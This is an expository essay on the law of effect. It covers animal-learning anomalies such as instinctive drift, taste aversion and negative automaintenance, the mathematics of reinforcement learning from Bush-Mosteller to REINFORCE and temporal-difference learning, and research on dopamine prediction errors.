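The Brelands' evidence consists of anecdotes about failures in their own business. They chose their examples more or less at random from a much larger number and published no training records. They rarely said how many animals had attempted a task, so readers can't tell from their report how common drift is. They trained thousands of animals successfully, which suggests that drift was the exception. They also had no comparison groups, such as pigs that carried coins for some reward other than food.

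On the other hand, the Brelands knew Skinner's methods well and had strong commercial reasons to make them work. Their report is good evidence that a rewarded act can deteriorate while the rewards continue. Meehl had attributed his imaginary cat's failure with the liver to a stronger, interfering response, but the pigs' behavior is harder to explain that way, because a wooden coin isn't food and the pigs had carried the coins properly for weeks. The interfering response appeared only after the coins had led to food many times, so the training itself probably helped produce it.

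### Taste with sickness, light and noise with shock

John Garcia came to the subject while studying low doses of radiation. He and his colleagues noticed that rats drank less from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber than from the glass bottles in their home cages. Perhaps the plastic gave the water a slight taste, which the rats had connected with feeling sick.

*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes the experiment that Garcia and Robert Koelling published in 1966. Rats licked saccharin-sweetened water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a noise. Garcia and Koelling then made some of the rats sick with radiation or lithium and gave others a shock to the feet. After several trials, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been sick mainly avoided the sweet taste, while those that had been shocked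 mainly avoided the light and noise.

The result is convincing because each punishment worked best with a different cue, which two simpler explanations don't predict. If tastes were easier to learn about than lights and noises, both groups should have avoided the taste more. If sickness were a worse punishment than shock, the sick rats should have avoided everything more.

Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers complained of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets as the cues and got the same pattern.

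A weakness of the original experiment was its lack of control groups. Sickness might temporarily make a rat wary of any new taste, and shock might make it wary of any new light or noise, even if it had not learned to associate the two. Domjan and his student Van Miller found in 1981 that both effects exist but wear off within hours. They then gave rats a single trial in which licking produced either a flash of light or a sweet taste, followed by lithium or shock. The next day, each rat received the punishment it had missed, so that all had experienced both. When tested a few days later, the rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before shock and a taste that had come before sickness. They showed no sign of having learned the other two combinations.

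Adult rats could have learned this bias from experience, since bad food makes them ill and lights don't. So Domjan and a colleague tested one-day-old rats, using the feel of a cardboard floor in place of the light. The newborns also connected taste with sickness and touch with shock, which experience after birth can hardly explain.

Thorndike expected learning to fail if a result came several minutes after the act, but adult rats can learn to avoid a taste when sickness follows hours later.

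### Pigeons that peck away their food

In 1968 Brown and Jenkins showed that a pigeon will start pecking a lit key without any shaping. They lit a key for a few seconds and then delivered grain, whatever the bird had done. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of the 70 birds pecked the key within 160 trials, even though food could not have reinforced the first peck.

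Williams and Williams (1969), in *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, went further and made pecking prevent food. The key lit up for six seconds and food followed, but if the bird pecked the key, the light went off and no food came on that trial. Ten birds trained under this rule from the beginning all started pecking, and only one stopped. Other birds, which had earlier received food after pecking, kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials under the new rule, only slightly less often than before.

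*The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* describes an experiment in which pecking a red key cancelled food but pecking a white one made no difference. The pigeons were sensitive to the cancelling rule, though it did not stop them from pecking. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, suggested that the birds were making two kinds of peck. Short pecks came from the pigeon's normal way of feeding, and their frequency did not depend on their consequences, while the frequency of long pecks did. A rule that cancels food could therefore discourage long pecks without discouraging short ones.

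The persistence of the pecking is less certain. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, point out that a later experiment by Sanabria and colleagues found much less pecking. Its procedure was slightly different, and the birds may have differed too.

### Fear and the cats that licked themselves

Fear limits learning in a similar way. In 1970 the psychologist Robert Bolles reviewed experiments in which animals could avoid a shock by performing a particular act in time. How quickly they learned depended heavily on the act. Rats learned within a few trials to jump or run out of a place where they had been shocked, but many were very slow to learn to press a lever, or never learned. Bolles argued that a frightened animal does little except the defense reactions innate to its species, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, so it learns to avoid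 danger quickly only if the required act is one of these.

This may be why Miller's frightened rats ran from the white compartment more readily than they turned the wheel. However, the experiments Bolles compared differed in more than the act they required, so his evidence is less controlled than Domjan's.

*Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973) used one key color to signal food and another to signal shock, and a peck would prevent either. The pigeons pecked when food was coming and lost it, but didn't peck when shock was coming and received it. They did this because pecking is part of how a pigeon feeds and not part of how it defends itself.

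Thorndike had seen something similar in the 1890s. He let some cats out of a box whenever they licked themselves, and others whenever they scratched themselves. The cats learned to do this, but their movements then became smaller. The lick became a quick turn of the head with one or two movements of the tongue, and the scratch became a brief wave of the paw. If Thorndike didn't open the door after one of these feeble movements, the cat didn't immediately try again, although it would have if the task had been to work a latch. He admitted he couldn't explain either fact. He also noticed that cats learned most easily when the required act was something they already did when trying to get out, such as clawing at a loop.

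Martin Seligman, an American psychologist, brought such cases together in 1970. He argued that learning theorists had assumed an animal can connect any response or stimulus with any reinforcer about equally well. He proposed replacing this assumption with preparedness, a scale of how readily a species learns a particular connection. Animals learn a prepared connection after very few trials, an unprepared one after much practice, and a contraprepared one only after very many trials, if ever. For a rat, connecting taste with sickness is at the prepared end of the scale, and connecting light with sickness is near the contraprepared end. Evolution thus biases what reward can teach an animal, much as earlier training on text biases what reward can teach a language model.

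Preparedness is open to the same charge of circularity as Thorndike's satisfiers unless we can judge it from something other than the learning itself. Bolles's theory meets this condition because a researcher can watch what a species does when frightened and use that to predict which ways of avoiding shock it will easily learn.

### Skinner's reply

The Brelands had accused behaviorists of tacitly assuming that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate, that species hardly differ, and that all responses are about equally easy to attach to any stimulus. Skinner replied in 1966 and reprinted the reply in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969). He called the accusation a myth and insisted that no reputable student of animal behavior had ever held such views. Kimble's 1956 statement, however, comes close to the third assumption, about responses and stimuli.

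Skinner's main argument was that reinforcement shapes learned behavior much as natural selection shapes inherited behavior. Both can only act on behavior that first occurs for some other reason. A rat has to press a lever once before food can make it press again, and an animal has to make a cry before natural selection can favor the cry as a warning. Both can also build complicated behavior in stages. Skinner had trained a rat to carry a marble to a tube and drop it in, starting by giving food for any movement that rolled a marble off the edge of the floor. In the same way, the electric eel's current might have helped it sense nearby objects long before the current was strong enough to stun prey.

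The rat with the marble learned almost exactly the same task that the raccoon with the coins failed to learn. Skilled shaping may explain part of the difference, but the raccoon's habit of washing its food probably explains more.

Skinner found the Brelands' conclusion plausible and "not disturbing." He objected that they had used only food as a reward, so they couldn't be sure that the food had brought out the feeding behavior. Another experiment that Lewon and Domjan describe helps to answer this objection. A lever slid into the rats' chamber shortly before each reward, and the rats did not have to touch it. When the reward was food, they licked and gnawed the lever. When it was electrical stimulation of the brain, they mostly sniffed and pawed it. An animal's behavior toward a signal therefore depends on the reward that follows, as one would expect from the Brelands' account.

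Skinner also argued that learned behavior can overwhelm inherited behavior. In a project that trained pigeons to guide missiles, one hungry bird learned to peck very fast at a target. It then pecked just as fast at its food, couldn't pick up the grains, and began to starve. This is a weaker example than he thought, because pecking is how pigeons eat. The training sped up a feeding behavior, which is easier than replacing it with an unrelated one.

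Skinner also suggested that some apparent instincts are inherited reinforcers. A chick may inherit only a tendency to find its mother's nearness reinforcing, and learn to follow her because following usually brings her near. In the laboratory, a chick will learn to peck a key if pecking brings the mother figure closer. Shard theory rests on a similar assumption, that genes specify simple sources of reward more than fully formed desires.

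All this is a good answer to the claim that Skinner denied heredity, but a poor one to the complaint that psychologists had generalized too far from experiments with levers and keys. Skinner explained that experimenters choose signals, responses and rewards that suit the species and avoid those that bring out disruptive behavior. He also pointed to the "extraordinary uniformity" of the results across species, but at least some of that uniformity must come from how the experimenters chose their tasks. The results describe what reward does when no strong inherited response interferes, but they do not help predict when such a response will interfere.

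The modest form of the law of effect, that consequences influence behavior, still holds, because even the pigeons that lost food by pecking were sensitive to the cancelling rule. Meehl's Weak Law, which requires a reinforcer to work on every response the animal can learn, is harder to defend, because food reinforces many things a pigeon can do but is a poor reinforcer for leaving a lit key alone.

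### An innate response in competition with a learned one

Neither the Brelands nor Skinner explained in any detail how a reward can bring out behavior that loses the reward. In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) proposed a mathematical model to explain this. A light that predicts food prompts a pigeon to approach and peck, because evolution has built in that response to the prospect of food. This innate response competes with what the bird has learned from the results of its actions.

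In the model of Williams and Williams's experiment, the bird either pecks or holds back on each trial. It learns the average reward for holding back, *q*(hold), and for pecking, *q*(peck). It also learns *v*, the average reward over all trials, which reflects how well the light predicts food. The probability that it holds back is:

P(hold) = σ( μ [ (1 − ω)(*q*(hold) − *q*(peck)) − ω*v* ] )

The function σ turns the number in parentheses into a probability, with zero giving one half and larger numbers giving higher probabilities. The number μ sets how sharply the bird favors the stronger tendency. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much influence the innate response has.

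Suppose food is worth 1. Holding back always brings food and pecking never does, so *q*(hold) approaches 1 and *q*(peck) stays at 0. If ω is 2/3, the learned tendency to hold back has a strength of 1/3 × 1, or 1/3. A bird that holds back half the time gets food on half the trials, so *v* is 1/2, and the innate tendency to peck has a strength of 2/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/3. Because the two tendencies are equally strong, the bird goes on pecking half the time. In the simulations, a bird with ω at 0.2 came to hold back on nearly every trial, but a bird with ω at 0.8 did so on only about 40 percent.

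The simulated bird has learned that pecking loses food, but it still pecks. When it pecks less, it gets more food, which makes the light a better sign of food and strengthens the urge to peck.

Dayan and colleagues cite other animals that seem to be caught in the same way. In an experiment by Hershberger, chicks had to run away from food to reach it, and they could not learn to do this. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler put food on the far side of a bent fence and released dogs at different distances from it. Dogs released far enough away ran around the fence to the food, but those released close to the food ran straight at it and got stuck.

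The Brelands' raccoon and pigs worked properly at first and went wrong later, a change the model does not simulate. Dayan and colleagues suggest that this happened as planning gave way to habit. An animal that plans can foresee that rubbing the coins will delay its food, but one acting from habit cannot, so it would be less able to suppress an innate response. They proposed testing this by damaging the brain areas that support either planning or habit.

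Dayan and colleagues do not think that the innate response necessarily serves a separate goal. A pigeon that pecks at the light and one that holds back may both be trying to get food, the first by a cruder method. If so, the raccoon's rubbing is poor evidence that it had come to want something new.

The weakest part of the model is ω, which Dayan and colleagues set by hand. They expect it to be fairly high in most animals, because evolution has had a long time to make innate responses useful, but they had little data. Lesaint and colleagues used a related model to reconcile the persistent pecking that Williams and Williams saw with the weaker pecking that Sanabria and colleagues found. In their simulations, some birds are strongly drawn to the signal and others to the place where the food arrives, as researchers have observed in rats. Lesaint and colleagues also chose their settings by hand,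 so their result shows only that differences between birds could explain the conflict.

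## The mathematics from the law of effect to reinforcement learning

The learned averages *q* and *v* in Dayan and colleagues' model of the pecking pigeon come from reinforcement learning, which grew partly out of attempts to build machines that learn by Thorndike's law. The law was too vague to program, because Thorndike never specified exactly how much one success should strengthen a response, or how to divide the credit among several acts when the reward comes late.

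### Machines that learned from pleasure and pain

In a 1948 report, the British mathematician Alan Turing sketched a machine with a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine reached a situation it had no instruction for, it would pick an instruction at random and record it provisionally. A pain signal would cancel all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. This is a crude version of the law of effect, because a single success fixes a response permanently.

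Turing did little more with the idea, but others built machines that learned by trial and error. In the early 1950s the American engineer Claude Shannon demonstrated Theseus, a mechanical mouse that explored a maze while relays under the floor stored the turns that had worked. In his 1954 doctoral thesis, Marvin Minsky, later a founder of artificial intelligence, described a learning machine whose parts were meant to resemble the modifiable connections between brain cells. In 1961 he gave the name "credit assignment" to the problem of working out which of many decisions deserve credit for a success.

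The British researcher Donald Michie built a learning machine out of matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each box stood for one position in tic-tac-toe and held colored beads, one color for each possible move. To choose a move, Michie drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, he added beads to the boxes used or took beads away, depending on the result, so moves that led to wins became more likely.

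Psychologists were meanwhile turning the law into equations. In the 1950s Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller described learning as a change in the probability *p* of a response. In the simplest version, each reward moves the probability a fixed fraction *a* of the way toward 1:

p ← p + a(1 − p)

If *a* is 0.2, a response that starts at 0.10 rises to 0.28, then 0.42, then 0.54.

Rules of this kind work badly when every response earns a reward. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes Pólya's urn, which behaves like a matchbox whose every draw is rewarded. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this forever. The proportion of red balls always settles to a fixed value, but that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and depends largely on the early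 draws. A learner that strengthened whatever it did would acquire preferences by luck in much the same way, as Skinner thought his superstitious pigeons had.

### How supervised learning took over

In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark used a digital computer to simulate a neural network that learned from reward. Their next paper was entirely about sorting patterns into classes, and most neural network researchers also turned to this problem. They could use supervised learning for it, in which every training example comes with the correct answer and the algorithm reduces the difference between that answer and the network's output.

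Suppose a machine has to choose one of five levers and pulls the second. A supervised learning algorithm is then given the correct answer, the fourth lever. A reinforcement learning algorithm gets only a reward, such as 0.3, and can't determine whether another lever would give a larger reward until the machine tries it.

Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, argues that many researchers confused reinforcement learning with supervised learning because both seem to involve learning from errors. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff compared their network to a worker improved by a boss through trial and error, although their algorithm actually corrected the network against known answers. Widrow and two colleagues did study learning from success and failure in 1973, and showed how a program could learn blackjack that way, but this was an isolated effort.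 Many other artificial intelligence researchers had turned away from learning and toward programs that manipulate symbols.

Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force, did much to revive the older idea. In 1972 he proposed that each neuron follows the law of effect individually. When a neuron fires, the connections that helped make it fire become eligible for change. They grow stronger if reward soon follows and weaker if punishment does. Klopf thought that intelligent behavior could come from interactions among a vast number of these pleasure-seeking cells.

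In the late 1970s, Andrew Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether Klopf's idea was new and worth pursuing. Richard Sutton joined later as a graduate student. They concluded that the idea was both, because researchers had mostly neglected this kind of learning.

In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson wrote a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The program could push the cart left or right, and its only feedback was a penalty when it failed, perhaps long after the push that caused the failure. One part of the program, the critic, learned to predict failure from the state of the cart and pole, and another part, the actor, chose the pushes. If a push led to a state with better prospects than the critic had predicted, the actor became more likely to push the same way when the earlier state recurred. The actor therefore got useful feedback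 after every push.

### What optimal control added

Engineers had approached such problems from a different direction, called optimal control, which asks how to run a process so that it does best over time. In the mid-1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to break a long sequence of decisions into single steps. If each action *a* leads from a situation *s* to a known next situation *s′* and brings a reward *r*, the value of *s* is:

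V(s) = the largest value, over all actions *a*, of r + γV(s′)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. In the maze described earlier, the left branch leads to rewards of 0 and 4 and the right branch to 2 and 3. With γ at 1, the left branch has a value of 4 and the right a value of 3, so the best first turn is left. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, works backward from the rewards in this way.

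This gave reinforcement learning a long-term objective, whereas Thorndike's law deals with what follows an act closely.

Dynamic programming needs a complete description of how actions lead to situations and rewards. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that reinforcement learning solves the same equation from experience, and updates only the situation just visited instead of every situation at once. This makes larger problems manageable, but learning takes more steps and the guarantees are weaker. Rawat finds that exact calculation, where it is possible, generally does as well as reinforcement learning or better.

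In 1989 Chris Watkins brought the two approaches together in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation from experience, without a model of the actions' effects.

### Thorndike's sentence as an equation

The rule that most resembles Thorndike's law is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It adjusts the policy directly. After an action, it changes the policy's weights, θ, as follows:

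θ ← θ + α × G × ∇π(A|S, θ) / π(A|S, θ)

Here S is the situation, A is the action taken, and π(A|S, θ) is the probability the policy gave it. The return, G, is the total reward from that point to the end of the attempt. The gradient, ∇π, is the direction of change in the weights that raises the probability of A in S fastest. The step size, α, scales how far the weights move.

Almost every part of Thorndike's sentence has a counterpart in this rule:

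| Thorndike's law | REINFORCE |
|---|---|
| An animal makes several responses to one situation | The policy gives each action a probability in S and picks one at random |
| Satisfaction follows a response | G is positive |
| The response becomes more firmly connected with the situation | The weights move along ∇π, so A becomes more likely in S |
| Discomfort weakens the connection | G is negative, so the weights move the other way |
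| More satisfaction strengthens the connection more | The change is proportional to G |

Thorndike had nothing like REINFORCE's division by π, the probability that the policy gives to the chosen action. Without this division, an action that the policy already favored would be strengthened more often and could come to dominate just because it was chosen frequently. The division cancels this advantage. REINFORCE also credits an action with all the reward that follows it, however late.

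Unlike Thorndike's law, REINFORCE comes with a proof that, on average, each change moves the weights in a direction that increases the expected return, so with small enough steps the policy improves. But the algorithm may settle on a policy that is better than similar policies without being the best overall. Learning can also be slow, because a single return depends heavily on luck.

### A puzzle box with two responses

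Imagine a cat that can either pull a loop, which opens the door, or claw at the bars, which achieves nothing. Escaping brings a reward of 1. The policy stores a preference, *h*, for each response, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

P(pull) = e^h(pull) / (e^h(pull) + e^h(claw))

Only the gap between the two preferences matters. If clawing leads by 2.20, the cat pulls the loop with a probability of 0.10.

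With two responses, REINFORCE raises the preference for the response just made by α × G × (1 − its probability) and lowers the other preference by the same amount. If α is 1, the first successful pull adds 0.90 to the preference for pulling and subtracts 0.90 from the preference for clawing. The gap between the two preferences shrinks to 0.40, and the probability of pulling rises to about 0.40. The next two successful pulls raise it to about 0.69 and 0.81. The cat needs ten acts on average to escape at first, but only about 1.2 after three successes.

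This simulated cat improves quickly at first and then more slowly, without any insight. But the step size is arbitrary, so we can't use the example to predict how fast a real cat will learn.

### Why an expected reward changes nothing

Researchers usually subtract a baseline, *b*, from the return, so that REINFORCE uses G − b in place of G. A natural baseline is the learner's expected reward. Before its first success, the cat pulls the loop a tenth of the time, so its expected reward is 0.10. A successful pull then counts as 0.90 instead of 1, and it raises the probability of pulling to about 0.36 instead of 0.40.

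With the baseline, the cat also learns from clawing. The reward of zero is 0.10 less than expected, so each failure raises the probability of pulling from 0.100 to about 0.102. These small changes add up because the cat claws nine times as often as it pulls. On average, the gap between the preferences shrinks by 0.18 per act with or without the baseline. The baseline doesn't change the average direction of learning, but a good one makes learning depend less on luck.

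If the door opened whatever the cat did, every act would bring a reward of 1. Without a baseline, each act would become more likely whenever the cat performed it, so the cat's preferences would drift at random. With a baseline of 1, the difference between the reward and the expectation would always be zero, and the preferences would stay the same. A fully expected reward is no evidence that an act was better than the alternatives.

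The reward still helps maintain the behavior. If the door stopped opening, the difference would be −1, and whatever the cat had just done would become less likely. But a response that has become almost certain weakens slowly at first. If the cat pulls the loop with a probability of 0.99 and a pull fails, the probability falls only to about 0.9898. A strong habit can therefore outlast the reward for a while, even under this simple rule.

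### Conditioned reinforcement as a prediction

Psychologists had already found in Pavlovian experiments that animals learn little from rewards they expect. In one such experiment, a rat first learns that a tone means food. The experimenter then turns on a light with the tone and keeps giving food. The rat learns much less about the light than it would have without the earlier training, a result called blocking.

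In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a simple rule. In its basic form, each signal present on a trial changes its strength by:

change in V = α(R − total V)

R is the size of the reward, total V is the combined prediction from all the signals present, and the difference between them is the prediction error. If the tone already predicts a reward of 1 and the light is then added, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, and the light gains no value. If both signals are new and α is 0.5, each gains 0.5 on the first trial. A signal therefore gains value only when the reward is at least partly unexpected, so the older idea that pairing makes a signal valuable was incomplete.

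The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot explain how a signal gains value from another signal that comes before the food. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the late 1970s and 1980s, does this by updating predictions from moment to moment. The prediction error, δ, at each step is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The algorithm then adds αδ to V(s). The error compares the old prediction with the reward just received plus the new prediction, so the algorithm can improve a prediction before the final result is known. Barto explains that Arthur Samuel used a similar idea in a 1959 checkers program, which adjusted the score of each board position to be closer to the scores of positions that would probably follow.

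Take a trial in which a light comes on, then a click sounds, then food worth 1 arrives. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, with both values starting at zero. Their values after each trial are:

| Trial | Value of the light | Value of the click |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

On the first trial, only the click gains value, because it alone comes just before the food. On the second, the light is followed by a click that already has a value of 0.50. This gives the light an error of 0.50 and raises its value to 0.25, so the click now adds value to the light just as the food added value to the click.

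The same calculation explains why a click can reinforce lever pressing. Suppose the click has reached a value of 1, and a rat's press now produces the click but no food. Being in the chamber starts with a value of zero, so the first click gives an error of 1, and an actor that learns from this error becomes more likely to press. The missing food then gives an error of −1, which lowers the value of the click. If α is 0.1, the click after the second press gives an error of 0.80, and the click after the third gives 0.63. The error reaches zero at the tenth press, then becomes negative and weakens the pressing.

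In this account, a conditioned reinforcer works because it raises the prediction of reward, and it gradually loses its effect if that prediction is repeatedly wrong. This fits Skinner's light but not the miser's lasting love of money. Either something else must be rewarding the miser, or the prediction has stopped changing. If learning has been switched off, as it may be in a trained network, prediction errors cannot correct a value.

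Temporal-difference learning also made a surprising prediction about blocking. If the new signal begins before the old one, the new signal should still gain value and the old one should lose some. Nobody had observed this when Sutton and Barto proposed the model, but James Kehoe and two colleagues found it in 1987 when they conditioned the movement of rabbits' third eyelids. Their result is better evidence for the model than a fit to results that were already known. The model still leaves out a good deal, such as how an animal turns a prediction into a response.

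Programs can also handle delay with eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent situations and actions. After a prediction error, the program updates what it has learned about each recorded situation and action in proportion to what is left of its trace. Hull had proposed a very similar mechanism for animals. He thought that traces of an act last for 30 or 40 seconds and that conditioned reinforcers bridge longer delays.

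### When learning leads to matching

Rules like these can also produce the matching law, under which an animal divides its responses in proportion to the rewards they bring. Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, proved that matching is the usual result when the covariance between reward and neural activity drives changes in the brain's connections. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above or below their averages together.

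Their result applies to the simulated cat. Its preference for pulling changes by the reward times the difference between what it did (1 for a pull, 0 for a claw) and its probability of pulling. The average change equals the covariance between pulling and reward. Learning settles when this covariance reaches zero. This happens either when both responses earn the same average reward, which is another way of stating the matching law, or when the cat gives up one response entirely.

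When each response has its own fixed chance of paying, matching in this sense is also the best policy. The two can differ when present choices affect later rewards. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, give an example that we can picture as two feeders:

| Previous choice | Chance of food on the left | Chance of food on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.2 |
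| Right | 1 | 0.4 |

Suppose an animal has no memory and goes left with some probability. If it goes left a quarter of the time, it gets food on 45 percent of its choices, the best it can do without memory. But going left then yields food 75 percent of the time and going right only 35 percent, so a rule that compares current returns will make it go left more often. This continues until it goes left three-quarters of the time, when either choice yields food 25 percent of the time. The animal is now matching, and it gets little more than half as much food as before.

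Going left lowers the chance of a reward from the left feeder on the next choice. A rule that credits each reward only to the latest choice does not account for this effect. Sakai and Fukai proved more generally that a learner matches when it tries to maximize reward but ignores how its past choices affect its current reward. In their simulations, a simple actor–critic program matched, while Q-learning without any record of past choices did not.

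A learner can do better in two ways. It can give each choice credit for later rewards as well, as REINFORCE does when it uses the full return. Loewenstein and Seung similarly found that learning generally maximizes reward when it depends on the covariance of reward with all past activity. The learner can also remember relevant information about the past. An animal that remembers its last choice can alternate between the feeders and get food 60 percent of the time. Sakai and Fukai showed that an actor–critic program with the right memory can reach the best policy using the same learning rule that otherwise leads to matching.

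In other settings, matching is a good strategy. *Matching provides efficient decisions* reports simulations of 1,000 situations with two to ten options on variable-interval schedules. In these simulations, a learner that matched collected 86.7 percent of the possible gain after evaluating the options once. A learner that tried to maximize needed an average of 29 evaluations to do as well.

There is some evidence that animals use a rule of this kind. Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, let individual fruit flies choose repeatedly between two odors while the chances of reward changed. The 18 flies roughly followed the matching law, though their preferences were slightly weaker than it predicts. Their choices pointed to a rule that compares reward with an expectation built up over many choices. The choices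 did not fit a simple policy of repeating an act that had just been rewarded and switching after one that had not.

Several different algorithms produce matching, however, so matching alone cannot show which rule is at work. A brain may also be unable to carry out a covariance rule exactly. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, points out that a real connection between neurons is unlikely to subtract the average completely. Small errors could then build up and push the connection's strength far from the value the theory predicts.

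### What the mathematics changed

Thorndike and Skinner had to find out by experiment what would reinforce a particular animal, whereas in reinforcement learning a designer chooses the reward. Barto describes this reward as a number from a critic, which needs no information about the right action, or even about which action the learner took. Rawat makes a similar contrast between economists, who try to work out people's preferences from their behavior, and engineers, who usually take the objective as given.

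The old charge of circularity therefore loses its force, because we know what the reward is before training starts. But we still don't know what the trained system wants. The mathematical version of the law doesn't refer to satisfaction, and nothing in the REINFORCE equation requires the learner to like the reward. The policy doesn't even need the reward as an input, because the training algorithm can use the reward to change the weights, and the trained policy can then choose actions from the situation alone.

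The law also changed when programs used the same weights for many situations. Thorndike described a bond between one situation and one response, which a program can imitate by storing a separate number for each pair. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, too many to store this way. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon used a neural network instead, so what it learned from one position also affected its moves in similar positions it had never seen.

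Suppose the simulated cat has two puzzle boxes, A and B, and pulls the loop with a probability of 0.10 in each. Its tendency to pull in each box is the sum of a weight for that box and a weight shared by both. One rewarded pull in box A raises the weight for box A and the shared weight by 0.90 each. The probability of pulling then rises to 0.40 in box A, as before, and to about 0.21 in box B, where the cat has never pulled the loop. After three rewarded pulls in box A, the probability in box B reaches about 0.40.

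If the loop also opens box B, the cat has a head start, but otherwise it has acquired a useless habit in a box where nobody rewarded it. Similarly, Thorndike's real cats clawed more in a new box after clawing had opened an old one. In the simulation, we know what the boxes share because we chose the weights. A deep network learns its own representations of situations, so a designer who rewards one response may not know which others will change with it.

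## Recordings and stimulation of dopamine neurons

In behavioral experiments, researchers can only infer from what an animal does next that a response has been strengthened. If reward strengthens responses, something in the brain must cause the strengthening, and neuroscientists can look for it directly. They record from cells that might carry a signal that does this, then activate those cells at chosen moments to see whether the animal learns.

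The main candidates are midbrain neurons that release dopamine. There are few of them, but they reach much of the brain, including the striatum, which helps select actions.

### A match with the prediction error

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys with the temporal-difference learning algorithm. When a drop of juice came unexpectedly, the neurons fired a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a cue meant juice, they fired at the cue and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its usual level at about the time the juice was due. The firing therefore rose when the algorithm's prediction error would be positive, stayed level when it would be zero, and fell when it would be negative.

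*Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes how such a burst could change behavior. The striatum receives signals about the situation from other parts of the brain. The dopamine that follows an unexpected reward strengthens the connections that were active just before it, some of which help start movements. This mechanism resembles Thorndike's bond between situation and response, and *How may the basal ganglia contribute to auditory categorization and speech perception?* cites his law of effect when describing it.

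The firing of dopamine neurons matches reward prediction errors less closely than textbooks suggest. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021), in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, cite meta-analyses in which the match varies considerably with the details of the experiment. Recordings also can't show that the firing causes learning.

### Switching the signal on

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this in rats whose dopamine neurons contained a light-sensitive protein. This technique, called optogenetics, let the researchers make the neurons fire by shining a laser through an optical fiber.

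The rats first learned that a sound meant they could get sugar water from a port. For four more days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. Because the rats already expected the sugar, they should have learned little about the light, an effect called blocking. But one group received a second of laser pulses with each delivery of sugar. When the light later came on alone, these rats spent more time in the port on the first trial than either littermates without the protein or rats stimulated between trials. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference was just short of statistical significance.

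In another test, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar with water, and later with nothing. Rats normally lose interest quickly, but those stimulated when the sugar was due kept visiting the port more than the others, and some of the difference remained a day later without the laser. The stimulation apparently didn't work by making the sugar more attractive, since rats stimulated while drinking one of two flavors did not come to prefer that flavor.

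This is good evidence that dopamine firing can cause learning, but it doesn't show whether the rats learned to value the light itself or to expect sugar after it. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, cues followed by stimulation gained no value of their own. The rats linked them to whatever came next, even when that was a neutral cue. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, also found that dopamine release tracks errors in predicting neutral cues. Dopamine may therefore help animals learn which events follow which, as Tolman's rats did, as well as how good things are.

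### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the prediction-error account altogether. They propose that an animal that receives a reward searches its memory for what came before the reward, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning, such as rewards and the cues that lead to them.

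Suppose a tone sounds ten times an hour and sugar always follows. An experimenter then adds ten drops of sugar an hour without the tone. The tone still predicts sugar perfectly, but it now comes before only half of the drops. An animal can convert the backward relation into the forward one with Bayes' rule:

P(sugar after tone) = P(tone before sugar) × (rate of sugar / rate of tones)

Here that gives 0.5 × 20/10, or 1.

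Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice, each chosen because the two theories predicted different results. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, every 12 seconds on average. The prediction error should have been largest at the start, when the mice expected nothing, but the dopamine response to sugar grew with experience. In another, mice stopped licking for a tone that no longer brought sugar, yet the tone still triggered dopamine release long afterwards.

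They also trained mice on a chain in which one cue led to a second and then to sugar, while suppressing dopamine between the second cue and the sugar. Every mouse learned, although the suppression should have prevented this under temporal-difference learning, in which value reaches the first cue through the second.

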